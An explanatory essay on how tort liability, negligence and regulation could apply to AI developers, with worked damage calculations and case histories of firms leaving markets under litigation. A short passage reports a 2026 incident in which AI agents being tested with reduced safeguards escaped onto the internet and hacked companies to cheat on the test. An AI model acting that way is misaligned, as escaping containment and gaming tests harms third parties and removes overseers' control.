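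For the same reason, one of the main advantages Weil claims for liability applies to only part of his scheme. He argues that liability can work even though experts disagree about the dangers of AI, because it responds to injuries that have occurred. The Institute for Law & AI likewise wrote, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that liability "scales automatically with the risk". This is true of compensation for stolen money or a hospital bill, but to set damages for a catastrophe that has not happened, a court has to settle the same disagreement that would divide a legislature.

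A $5 billion award would not overdeter if the estimates behind it were right, because the developer would still expect to pay only $100 million. But mistaken estimates could overdeter. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 but developers expected juries to use 1 in 1,000, a developer with $50 billion would expect a 1 in 50 chance of losing all of it, an expected cost of $1 billion. If the model would earn $300 million before liability costs, the developer would release it under accurate awards but withhold it under the inflated ones. Juries could also underestimate the chance of catastrophe, which would lead the developer to take too much risk.

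Existing law would block most such awards. Weil thinks plaintiffs in AI cases could seldom prove the malice or recklessness that courts usually require. The award in his drug trial is also 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but they could not simply remove the limit on ratios, which comes from the federal Constitution. Another objection is that a few patients would receive money meant to reflect a risk to everybody. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

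An accident in July 2026 shows how hard the estimate would be. AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company to cheat on the test. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that OpenAI itself called this a "warning shot". A jury using Weil's formula would have to decide how likely a catastrophe had seemed before the test began, how much the missing safeguards contributed, and whether the agents would have been dangerous with them in place.

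### Proposals for new law

After this and other incidents, strict liability gained "a lot of traction", according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). A bipartisan group of US senators has called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Some supporters of strict liability think judges could impose it without Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* classes advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

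The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The bill would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Businesses and individuals that only use the models would be exempt from this liability, and developers could not pass the cost to them by contract.

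Weil's drug trial would fall far below these thresholds, and the bill has no equivalent of his formula. The bill would therefore make a developer pay for a $2 billion disaster but do little about a $10 trillion one. The threshold of 100 deaths may also be broader than it looks, because the bill adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to 100 unrelated deaths in a year, which most people would not call a catastrophe. Ball's prediction that lawyers would stretch catastrophe liability to cover ordinary events seems reasonable here, although plaintiffs would still have to prove that the models caused the deaths.

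The Institute for Law & AI gives contracts a larger role. In its comments in California, it accepts that excessive litigation is a reasonable concern and proposes that developers, users and the firms between them have wide freedom to divide or waive liability by agreement, except for harm to third parties. That exception brings the proposal fairly close to Ball's position after his exchange with Cullen.

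Other supporters of liability want courts to treat chatbots as products under existing law. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, told Axios that product liability and consumer protection law can address much of the problem while legislators debate. Most plaintiffs would still need to show a reasonable alternative design, but the court would examine the chatbot's design instead of its developers' conduct. Injured bystanders can usually bring product claims too, and sellers generally cannot use their terms of service to avoid claims for physical injury. Treating chatbots as products could therefore help a family like the one in *Raine* considerably, without a rule as broad as strict liability for all harm.

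### Should a company that cannot pay leave the market?

Weil responds to the charge of overdeterrence by arguing that liability stops only the activities that society should want to stop. If a new model's benefits exceed its risks, he says, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover those risks and continue at roughly the same pace. In this view, a company that leaves the market because it cannot pay for the harm it causes was staying in business at its victims' expense.

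He also expects most developers to make their models safer instead of leaving. He argues that AI developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. This argument is more convincing for some uses than for others. A developer can train a model to refuse to write phishing emails with little effect on honest users, but finding a software flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it in order to exploit it. The harder it is to separate the two uses, the more likely a developer is to block both.

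External benefits are the main exception, and Ramakrishnan uses them to argue against strict liability for misuse. In the earlier example, strict liability closed a service that earned 10 and caused harm of 20, even though its external benefit was 30. Weil accepts that letting developers avoid paying for harm can make sense if liability would destroy external benefits greater than the harm it prevents, and if the government has no more precise way to reward those benefits. He thinks grants, tax credits and prizes are more precise ways to do so.

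Strict liability combined with a subsidy equal to the external benefit would give the right result. The service would receive 10 + 30 − 20 = 20 and stay, while an otherwise identical service with an external benefit of only 5 would receive 10 + 5 − 20 = −5 and close. But someone would have to measure the benefit and pay for it. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, but that money does not necessarily reach a free chatbot or an openly released model. His answer works only if the first service receives a subsidy of at least 10, because it would otherwise close.

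His answer also assumes that a company's departure ends the harm. Weil acknowledges that developers might move to countries with weaker liability rules, and that victims could struggle to collect from a foreign company with few assets in the victims' country. The country with strict liability could then lose the developer's business and still suffer some of the harm.

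## The case for negligence backed by regulation

A third group would keep negligence as the main rule, make it easier for victims to use, and leave the largest risks to a regulator. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School makes the fullest case for this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the Berkman Klein Center, he is associate reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. American judges often follow the institute's summaries of the law.

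One attraction of negligence is that it applies broadly. Products liability mostly covers things that a company sells or distributes commercially, so it may not help people harmed by a model that was stolen or that its developer used only internally. OpenAI, for example, was still testing the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence covers such cases naturally, because it applies to any activity that foreseeably puts other people at risk.

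### What strict liability would discourage

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough from it to break into a crypto wallet. Under strict liability for misuse, the developer would owe the wallet's owner the stolen money, a result he thinks virtually every court would reject. He also imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. The university may properly have to pay, but making the developer pay as well would discourage it from supplying universities.

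Weil would reward external benefits like these with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for a whole service does not change the incentive on each answer. Say the government pays a developer $30 million a year because its chatbot gives free health information, and a user asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. If the developer is strictly liable whenever someone uses such an answer for self-harm, refusing to answer lowers its expected damages, and it receives the $30 million either way. To change that incentive, the government would have to pay for particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will do this soon. This seems a more serious problem for subsidies than the difficulty of measuring the total benefit, although a developer would lose users if its chatbot refused too often.

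Negligence avoids the problem only if courts can recognise a justified answer at low cost. Ramakrishnan admits that they sometimes won't, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. That would spare careful developers the cost of a trial, but careless developers would also escape liability whenever a judge ruled out a whole category of claims.

Ramakrishnan also opposes a narrower rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous capabilities. The ability to attack critical infrastructure without human help is an obvious candidate, but the ability to find flaws in code, whether sophisticated or simple, is harder to classify. He thinks courts could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids this difficulty by using the size of the harm as its test. But the bill could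 still make a developer pay for a disastrous cyberattack even if the same release had helped defenders prevent worse ones.

### Making negligence easier to prove

Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may recover nothing from the developer, because courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot's sexual messages may have the same difficulty. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He points to a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court upheld a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew or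 should have known of the danger. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design also compares an AI's conduct with a human's, but it does not require the victim to show that the developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan's other change is a malfunction rule. A plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still decide for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. A chatbot that suggested a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not have malfunctioned in this sense, so the patient would need other evidence of carelessness.

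The rule would generalize Lior's point about the self-driving car that runs a red light. Ramakrishnan expects most victims of obvious malfunctions to find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the cost of finding it lowers the settlement they can get and may stop some from suing. Expert witnesses could also be scarce, because many independent testers used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to new models.

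Ramakrishnan considers a serious malfunction strong evidence of carelessness. This is less certain than he suggests, because even careful developers cannot yet prevent every malfunction. If careless developers' chatbots encouraged suicide three times as often per conversation as careful developers' chatbots, and each group handled half of all conversations, careless developers would be responsible for 75% of the malfunctions. If they handled only a fifth of conversations, their share would be about 43%, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the malfunction alone would be wrong more often than right. The developer could at least explain this to the jury under the milder version of the rule, but under the stronger version it would need good records of its precautions.

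Victims must also show that the carelessness caused their injury. In the example, a third of the careless developers' malfunctions would have happened even with proper care. Weil sees the difficulty of proving causation as a reason for strict liability, since nobody can trace the effect of a missing test through a model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. The parents in *Raine* allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Under the *Zuchowicz* approach, they might not need to prove what the longer evaluation would have found, though not every court is as favorable to plaintiffs.

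### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a judgment-proof developer better incentives than strict liability does. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause a $200 billion disaster. The chance of disaster is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose one of three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to society | Developer's expected damages under strict liability | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
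|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer stops at the basic one. Moving to the advanced regime would cost the developer another $40 million and reduce its expected damages by only $25 million, because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

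Under negligence, the developer pays only $50 million for the advanced regime if courts accept it as reasonable care. The basic regime would cost $60 million, including damages. The developer therefore chooses the advanced regime, which halves the chance of disaster.

This result depends on the court requiring less than the best precaution. A court that weighed costs and harms accurately would see that the comprehensive regime costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so it would find a developer with only the advanced regime negligent. The developer still would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive regime, since even doing nothing has an expected cost of only $100 million. Because the advanced regime would no longer protect it from liability, the developer would return to the basic one, as it would under strict liability. Ramakrishnan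 writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes, but with these numbers the incentive is too small to justify the comprehensive one.

Unpredictable juries weaken the incentive further. If juries never accept the basic regime as reasonable, the advanced regime saves the developer money only when they are more than 60% likely to accept it. If they accept the basic regime one time in ten, that threshold rises to 80%. Once they accept the basic regime one time in five, the advanced regime saves no money even if they are certain to accept it.

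A richer developer would have more to lose. If courts were accurate, it would buy the comprehensive regime once its assets passed $30 billion under negligence, but only above $37.5 billion under strict liability, so negligence is better between those figures. Below $30 billion, the two rules produce the same choice unless courts accept less than the best precaution.

Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule helps people in a company who argue for caution. A general counsel can tell the chief executive that thorough testing might save the company after a disaster. Under strict liability, a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company whether or not it had tested, so the lawyer's argument would be weaker.

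### Can releasing a model be negligent?

Weil doubts that courts will use negligence to question the decision to release a system. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, he says some failures come from behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil argues that a negligence claim fails in such a case because the court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer missed.

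Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. If nobody can make a model reasonably safe, a careful developer may have to keep it off the market. He cites a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge remarked that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Juries are told to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, even though economists may call such decisions activity levels. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that defended a release by saying it could not reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

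Ramakrishnan is probably right that a court can treat the release itself as careless, but his precedents mostly concern extreme risks. A drug that is too harmful for anyone to take is very different from a chatbot that helps hundreds of millions of people and injures a few. In Bolton v Stone, the cricket club won because the chance of a ball hitting someone on the road was so small. A jury could easily decide that releasing the chatbot was reasonable. American judges can also dismiss a claim that merely making a product was negligent, and Ramakrishnan accepts that they sometimes do.

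Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. Weil expects that defence to succeed, so the finding does little to refute him. In its answer to the *Raine* complaint, OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. If a jury accepts this as reasonable care, the parents' negligence claim fails, even if some risk to teenagers remained.

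Ramakrishnan's view fits catastrophic risks better. If a developer's own tests suggested a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $2 billion. Releasing a model worth $500 million to society would then be unreasonable, even if no better safeguard existed. But the jury would need a credible estimate of that probability, and experts would disagree about it just as they would about Weil's punitive damages.

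### Rules before the harm

A regulator could require the comprehensive regime before release, and the developer with $5 billion could afford its $200 million cost. This is one of the main reasons Ramakrishnan thinks courts are not enough. He also worries that a company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for might rush out another dangerous model while the lawsuits continue, hoping to earn enough to survive, since it would have little left to lose. Fear of liability can also discourage developers from investigating risks, and he doubts that any change to the liability rules would fully correct this.

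Another weakness of liability, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues, is that it leaves each company to judge its own risks, so the companies most eager to release powerful models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A regulator could demand the same basic precautions from all of them. Courts can also take years to reach a judgment, and most claims settle without a ruling that would guide other developers.

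Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers of the most capable models to investigate and reduce their risks, with government officials or independent experts checking their work before anyone is hurt. He would keep negligence liability as a backstop, because companies may gain influence over a regulator or know far more than its staff. He also suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties for developers that fail to investigate risks.

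In May 2024, Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung wrote that, if forced to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to tort law. Weil replied that August that tort law should be central. In September, Ramakrishnan was less keen on regulation than he is now. He argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He has since written that these capabilities "are now emerging". OpenAI reported in June 2026, for example, that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

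Ramakrishnan says understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage, which was his other reason for caution in 2024. A regulator could therefore still require the wrong precautions. His proposal partly allows for this by making investigating risks one of the regulator's main concerns.

Some people in AI safety have urged their colleagues to stop campaigning for strict liability and work on turning good safety practices into legal duties. For example, a legislature might require developers to test for particular kinds of misuse, and a court could treat failure to test as negligence. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) also wants the law to pay more attention to the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Supporters of this approach point out that courts already handle difficult engineering and medical evidence. They also doubt that AI is comparable to blasting,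 whose dangers everyone accepts. Before the incidents of 2026, they put strict liability's chance of success below 15%. That estimate looks low now that a bipartisan group of senators has called for civil and criminal liability.

They would also require the developer to prove that it was not at fault, as airlines must after some accidents. This could work well after a disaster, when the damages are large enough to pay for years of expert evidence. Someone who breaks a leg because of an AI system's mistake and loses $50,000 probably could not afford to contest the developer's account of its precautions. For losses of that size, a negligence rule may amount to no liability, and strict liability or no-fault insurance would give the victim a much better chance of being paid.

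## Whether liability drives firms out of markets

Opponents of strict liability expect it to drive useful products off the market, while Weil expects most developers to stay. Companies have left several American markets while facing heavy litigation. These cases give some evidence about who is right, although other conditions were usually changing at the same time.

### DuPont and the jaw implant

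The best-measured case, studied in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), began with Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration approved its implant in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but some years later they noticed that it was breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states against DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

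Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. They gave up very little by leaving, because polymer sales for implants were only 0.005% of what they earned from other industries.

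Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a simple model. Suppose the most that implant makers will pay for a unit of polymer is spread evenly between zero and $1. If the supplier has no liability and no production costs, it earns most by charging 50 cents, and half the implant makers buy. If each unit adds 50 cents in expected legal costs, the best price is 75 cents and only a quarter buy. Once the expected legal costs reach $1 per unit, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market.

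In this version, the size of the supplier's other business doesn't affect its decision to leave. In practice it did, because suppliers mostly charged every industry the same price, so covering the risk of implants would have meant charging car and textile makers more too. Negotiating special contracts with many small implant makers would probably have cost more than their business was worth. Plaintiffs with weak cases also prefer to sue a company that can pay a large award, and DuPont could pay one because of its other sales.

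To measure the effect on new devices, Galasso and Luo compared implants with other devices in 46,645 American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those had separate problems. After 1990, the average implant category had about 0.98 patents a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 it would have had if the earlier gap between implants and other devices had stayed the same. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the difference grew as more suppliers left.

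The loss of suppliers was probably an important cause of the fall in implant patents, though not necessarily the only one. Patients' fear of implants and implant makers' fear of being sued themselves could have caused a similar fall, but both would also have affected foreign companies that sold implants in the United States. Those companies could more easily buy polymers from foreign suppliers, which had less to fear from American courts. Implant patents by American companies fell significantly even relative to those by foreign companies. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations.

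The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 lets suppliers of raw materials get out of implant lawsuits early, unless they helped to design, test or make the implant or their material was defective. Four or five years after it passed, American implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to patents on other devices. This recovery is weaker evidence of liability's effect than the earlier fall, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and promising to cover their legal costs. Patents did not rise above the old level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed.

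DuPont kept winning its lawsuits under the existing law, so changing the standard of liability might not have kept it in the market. Its problem was the cost of defending itself, which the 1998 act reduced by allowing early dismissal. The damage also spread unusually far because so many implant makers depended on the same few suppliers. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over a device normally reduce new launches in that category but not in others.

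### Would a model provider do the same?

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could have the same problem, because start-ups matter a lot in both. Like DuPont, a company that sells access to a general-purpose model sells the same thing to many industries, knows little about what some customers do with it, and has far more money than most of them.

Suppose a start-up pays $20,000 a year to run a symptom checker on a provider's model. The provider thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of litigation that would cost it $40 million. Its expected legal cost is $40,000 a year, twice what the start-up pays, so it expects to lose money on this customer, even if the symptom checker is worth $1 million a year to patients. If the provider has $20 billion in revenue, turning the start-up away would have almost no effect on that revenue.

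The start-up could offer to pay $60,000 instead, and a model provider is better placed than DuPont to accept. Polymers often went through wholesalers, and buyers could resell them. A model provider usually has a contract with each business customer and measures each one's usage, so it can charge medical companies more or require them to carry insurance. Some suppliers that stayed in the implant market also demanded insurance. But either arrangement works only if the two sides can roughly agree on the risk, which is difficult for a new kind of product.

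Start-ups also have more alternatives than implant makers had. Finding and testing a substitute polymer was extremely expensive, and some materials had no other supplier. A start-up that loses access to one model can often switch to a competitor's, or download an open model and run it itself. The public therefore loses less when one provider withdraws, although the replacement may be less safe.

The biggest difference is who could have prevented the harm. DuPont sold an ordinary industrial material and told implant makers it had not made the material for medical use. If a symptom checker tells someone having a heart attack to go back to bed, the model produced the bad advice, and its developer might have been able to train it to do better. An exemption as broad as the one for polymer suppliers would therefore remove a useful incentive to improve the model. Such an exemption would make more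 sense when the model worked properly and the customer, for example, ignored the provider's warnings.

### Vaccines and light aircraft

In 1984, plaintiffs suing over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales at $2.80 a dose, according to an estimate quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Plaintiffs often claim much more than they receive, but manufacturers still struggled to get insurance. North Dakota State University's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025) reports that by the end of 1985, only one company was still making whooping cough vaccine in the United States.

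The 1986 act moved most injury claims into the federal compensation scheme, funded by a tax on each dose. An executive at Lederle, one of the manufacturers, told the trade publication Pink Sheet that lawsuits against makers of the combined vaccine fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. Lederle then cut its price. Even with a tax of $4.56 per dose, the vaccine cost 13% less than in 1986.

*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) compares four types of vaccine that the act covered with others that it did not, from 1980 to 1995. It estimates that the act raised output by about 4 million doses a year for each covered type, but finds no clear effect on prices or on clinical trials of new vaccines. When Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying for more hepatitis B and flu vaccination, the effect on output was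 three to six times as large. With only four covered types, one unusual vaccine could change these results a lot, but they suggest that manufacturers cared about demand at least as much as about lawsuits.

Competition may explain many of the other departures. A vaccine factory is expensive to build and each extra dose is cheap, so rival manufacturers tend to cut prices until all but one or a few leave the market. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, tested this on 241 American vaccine licences from 1901 to 2003, of which manufacturers withdrew 179. A vaccine with no competitor was less than half as likely to leave the market in a given year, while coverage by the compensation scheme made no significant difference. The number of licensed manufacturers fell from 26 in 1967 to 12 in 2002, even though the scheme operated for much of that period.

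This doesn't show that liability was harmless. The companies that most feared lawsuits had probably left before the scheme began, so the scheme could not have kept them. Danzon and Pereira also could not separate the effects of stricter product liability from those of federal vaccine purchasing, because both began in 1966. Liability seems a good explanation for the shortage of whooping cough vaccine in the mid-1980s, but a poor one for the whole decline in the number of manufacturers.

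The collapse in light aircraft was even larger. American manufacturers shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in the 1980s, and Piper was in bankruptcy by 1991. The aviation news outlet AIN (2024) reports that most people in the industry blamed product liability, especially for aircraft more than 40 years old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 set an 18-year limit on product liability suits over small aircraft. Shipments had tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and a former Cessna chairman said in the *Annual Industry Review* of GAMA, the manufacturers' trade association, that Congress had "literally brought the light aircraft industry back to life".

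The experts GAO consulted also considered the act the most important reason for the recovery in manufacturing, but they gave some credit to a strong economy and to shared ownership of business aircraft. They blamed the earlier collapse partly on recessions, the cost of flying and declining interest in it as a hobby. Shipments in 2000 were still only 16% of their 1978 level, and the average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999.

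Another reason to doubt that old aircraft were the whole problem is that Cessna could not escape lawsuits over aircraft it had already sold by stopping production. Those lawsuits could use up the money and insurance a manufacturer needed to continue, but the legal cost of making one more aircraft depended on future claims over that aircraft. For a new aircraft, the 1994 act removed only claims at least 18 years away.

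### AI companies under legal pressure

AI companies can respond to legal pressure by leaving a place, excluding a group of users or withdrawing a product. On 28 September 2026, Florida asked a court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. In *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, Scribner (2026) expects that if the court agrees, OpenAI will either change ChatGPT in Florida or stop offering some services there. Such a withdrawal would be weak evidence of overdeterrence, because OpenAI would be obeying a court order rather than weighing expected damages. The same applies to companies that stop offering AI therapy in Illinois, which has banned AI from providing therapy independently. Illinois's biometric privacy law is a better test, because some companies have withheld products from the state to avoid its penalties.

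In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it was ending open-ended chats for under-18s, who made up about 10% of its 20 million users according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing pointed to the lawsuits instead. That is plausible, but Garcia had sued a year earlier. By October 2025 the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating seven companies over chatbots and children, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Two senators had also just announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was due to liability.

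If Character.AI was right that its chats could harm teenagers even with perfect filters, excluding teenagers may have been ordinary caution. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the decision a "good first step", but she worried about how suddenly losing the characters would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on them. Character.AI did phase the chats out over several weeks, starting with a two-hour daily limit. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the company could reliably identify minors.

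OpenAI faced similar lawsuits but kept its younger users. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for minors. Meta let parents block their children's chats with its AI characters. Character.AI may have responded differently because it mainly sells conversation with invented characters, while teenagers also use ChatGPT for things like help with homework, which OpenAI can offer without companionship.

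In 2025, Google partly withdrew its open model Gemma after the model generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wrote to the company accusing it of defamation. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, and said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not for answering factual questions, Fortune (2025) reported. Developers could still use the model through their own software, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google therefore kept Gemma available for its stated purpose and closed an easy way to ask it about real people, which looks more like caution than overdeterrence.

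It is also unclear how much liability contributed to the withdrawal. Senator Marsha Blackburn had questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing, and a senator can cause a company more trouble than one defamation claim would. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by her office, shows that she sent a second letter after the withdrawal, complaining that Google had not responded meaningfully.

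The sums at stake have since grown. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued in October 2026, after Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. Some companies are trying to change the law before they face such a choice. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Implant makers also lobbied for their 1998 act, but DuPont had already left the market by then, so Congress could see what the public was losing.

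### How to tell whether an exit was excessive

A company's return after a change in the law shows that liability had kept it away, but not that the public was worse off without it. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they could not fully subtract the injuries those implants would have caused. The fall in patents is better evidence of overdeterrence, because it occurred at every level of quality and extended well beyond the kinds of implant that had failed. If lawsuits had mainly discouraged dangerous implants, the fall should have been narrower. However, Galasso and Luo measured quality by how often later patents cited an invention, which is a weak indicator of its safety.

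To make the same comparison for a chatbot, suppose a company excludes 2 million minors who each got $20 a year of value from it, or $40 million a year in total. If a death or serious injury counts as a loss of $10 million, the exclusion is excessive when it prevents fewer than four such harms a year. The $20 would be hard to estimate, since a teenager who depends on a chatbot may value it highly and still be better off without it.

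Researchers would also have to find out where the minors went. If most moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, the exclusion could prevent no injuries or even cause some. The most useful comparison would be between similar teenagers in two states, where the company excluded them in only one because of its liability rules. If injuries were equally common in both, the exclusion probably achieved little. A separate version for teenagers could also show whether excluding all minors from a similar service went further than necessary. It would have if the separate version kept most of the benefits and caused very few injuries.

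## Whether liability raises or lowers spending on safety

Liability gives a company that stays in a market reasons both to spend more on safety and to spend less. Each accident that the company prevents saves it more money. But liability also raises its costs and prices, so it has fewer sales over which to recover its safety spending.

Lost sales discourage safety research more than they discourage safety measures that are paid for per user. In the earlier chatbot example, safety cost $2 per user, so a developer that lost half its users also halved its safety bill. But discovering a better training method costs the same whether ten thousand people use the chatbot or a hundred million.

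Suppose 20 million people might subscribe to a chatbot, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $40 a year. The developer has only legal costs, which a research project would halve by halving the number of injuries. The table shows the highest yearly profit the developer could make with and without the project.

| Legal cost per user before the project | Profit without the project | Profit with the project | Most the developer would pay for the project |
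|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $162 million | $180.5 million | $18.5 million |
| $20 | $50 million | $112.5 million | $62.5 million |
| $40 | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| $60 | $0 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| $80 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the project cost $40 million a year, the developer would fund it when legal costs were $20 or $40 per user, but not when they were $4 or $60. At $80, even halving the injuries would not save the business. The polymer suppliers Galasso and Luo studied were in roughly that position. Whether more liability would increase safety research therefore depends partly on how much liability a company already faces.

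### Research spending by manufacturers

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that higher expected liability costs went with more product innovation among American manufacturers when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average company in the sample, liability costs raised R&D intensity by 15%. The effect was greater for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing importance of design-defect claims at the time.

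The data come from the early 1980s. They compare different companies, so they don't show what the same company did before and after a change in the law. Companies that make complicated and dangerous products may do more research and also attract more lawsuits, even if neither causes the other.

R&D intensity is also an awkward measure here because it normally means research spending divided by sales, so it can rise when sales fall. A company with $4 million of research spending and $100 million of sales has an intensity of 4%. A 15% increase in research spending would raise that to 4.6%, but so would a fall in sales to $87 million with no extra research.

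Much of the research may not have concerned safety either. *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2019) models a company that chooses both how safe and how novel its product will be. In the model, more liability always makes the product safer. Safer products attract more buyers, which makes new features more profitable. But if safety work makes new features more expensive to develop, perhaps because both need the same engineers, the company may cut back on novelty. Buyers can then lose more from the missing features than they gain from the added safety.

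In Lin and Zhang's basic model, the company pays a fixed sum if its product fails, however many units it has sold. The model therefore leaves out the way liability can raise the cost of each sale, as it does for the chatbot in the table. Lin and Zhang report that their main results still hold when the payment depends on sales, but they also assume that the company stays in business.

### Evidence from medical devices

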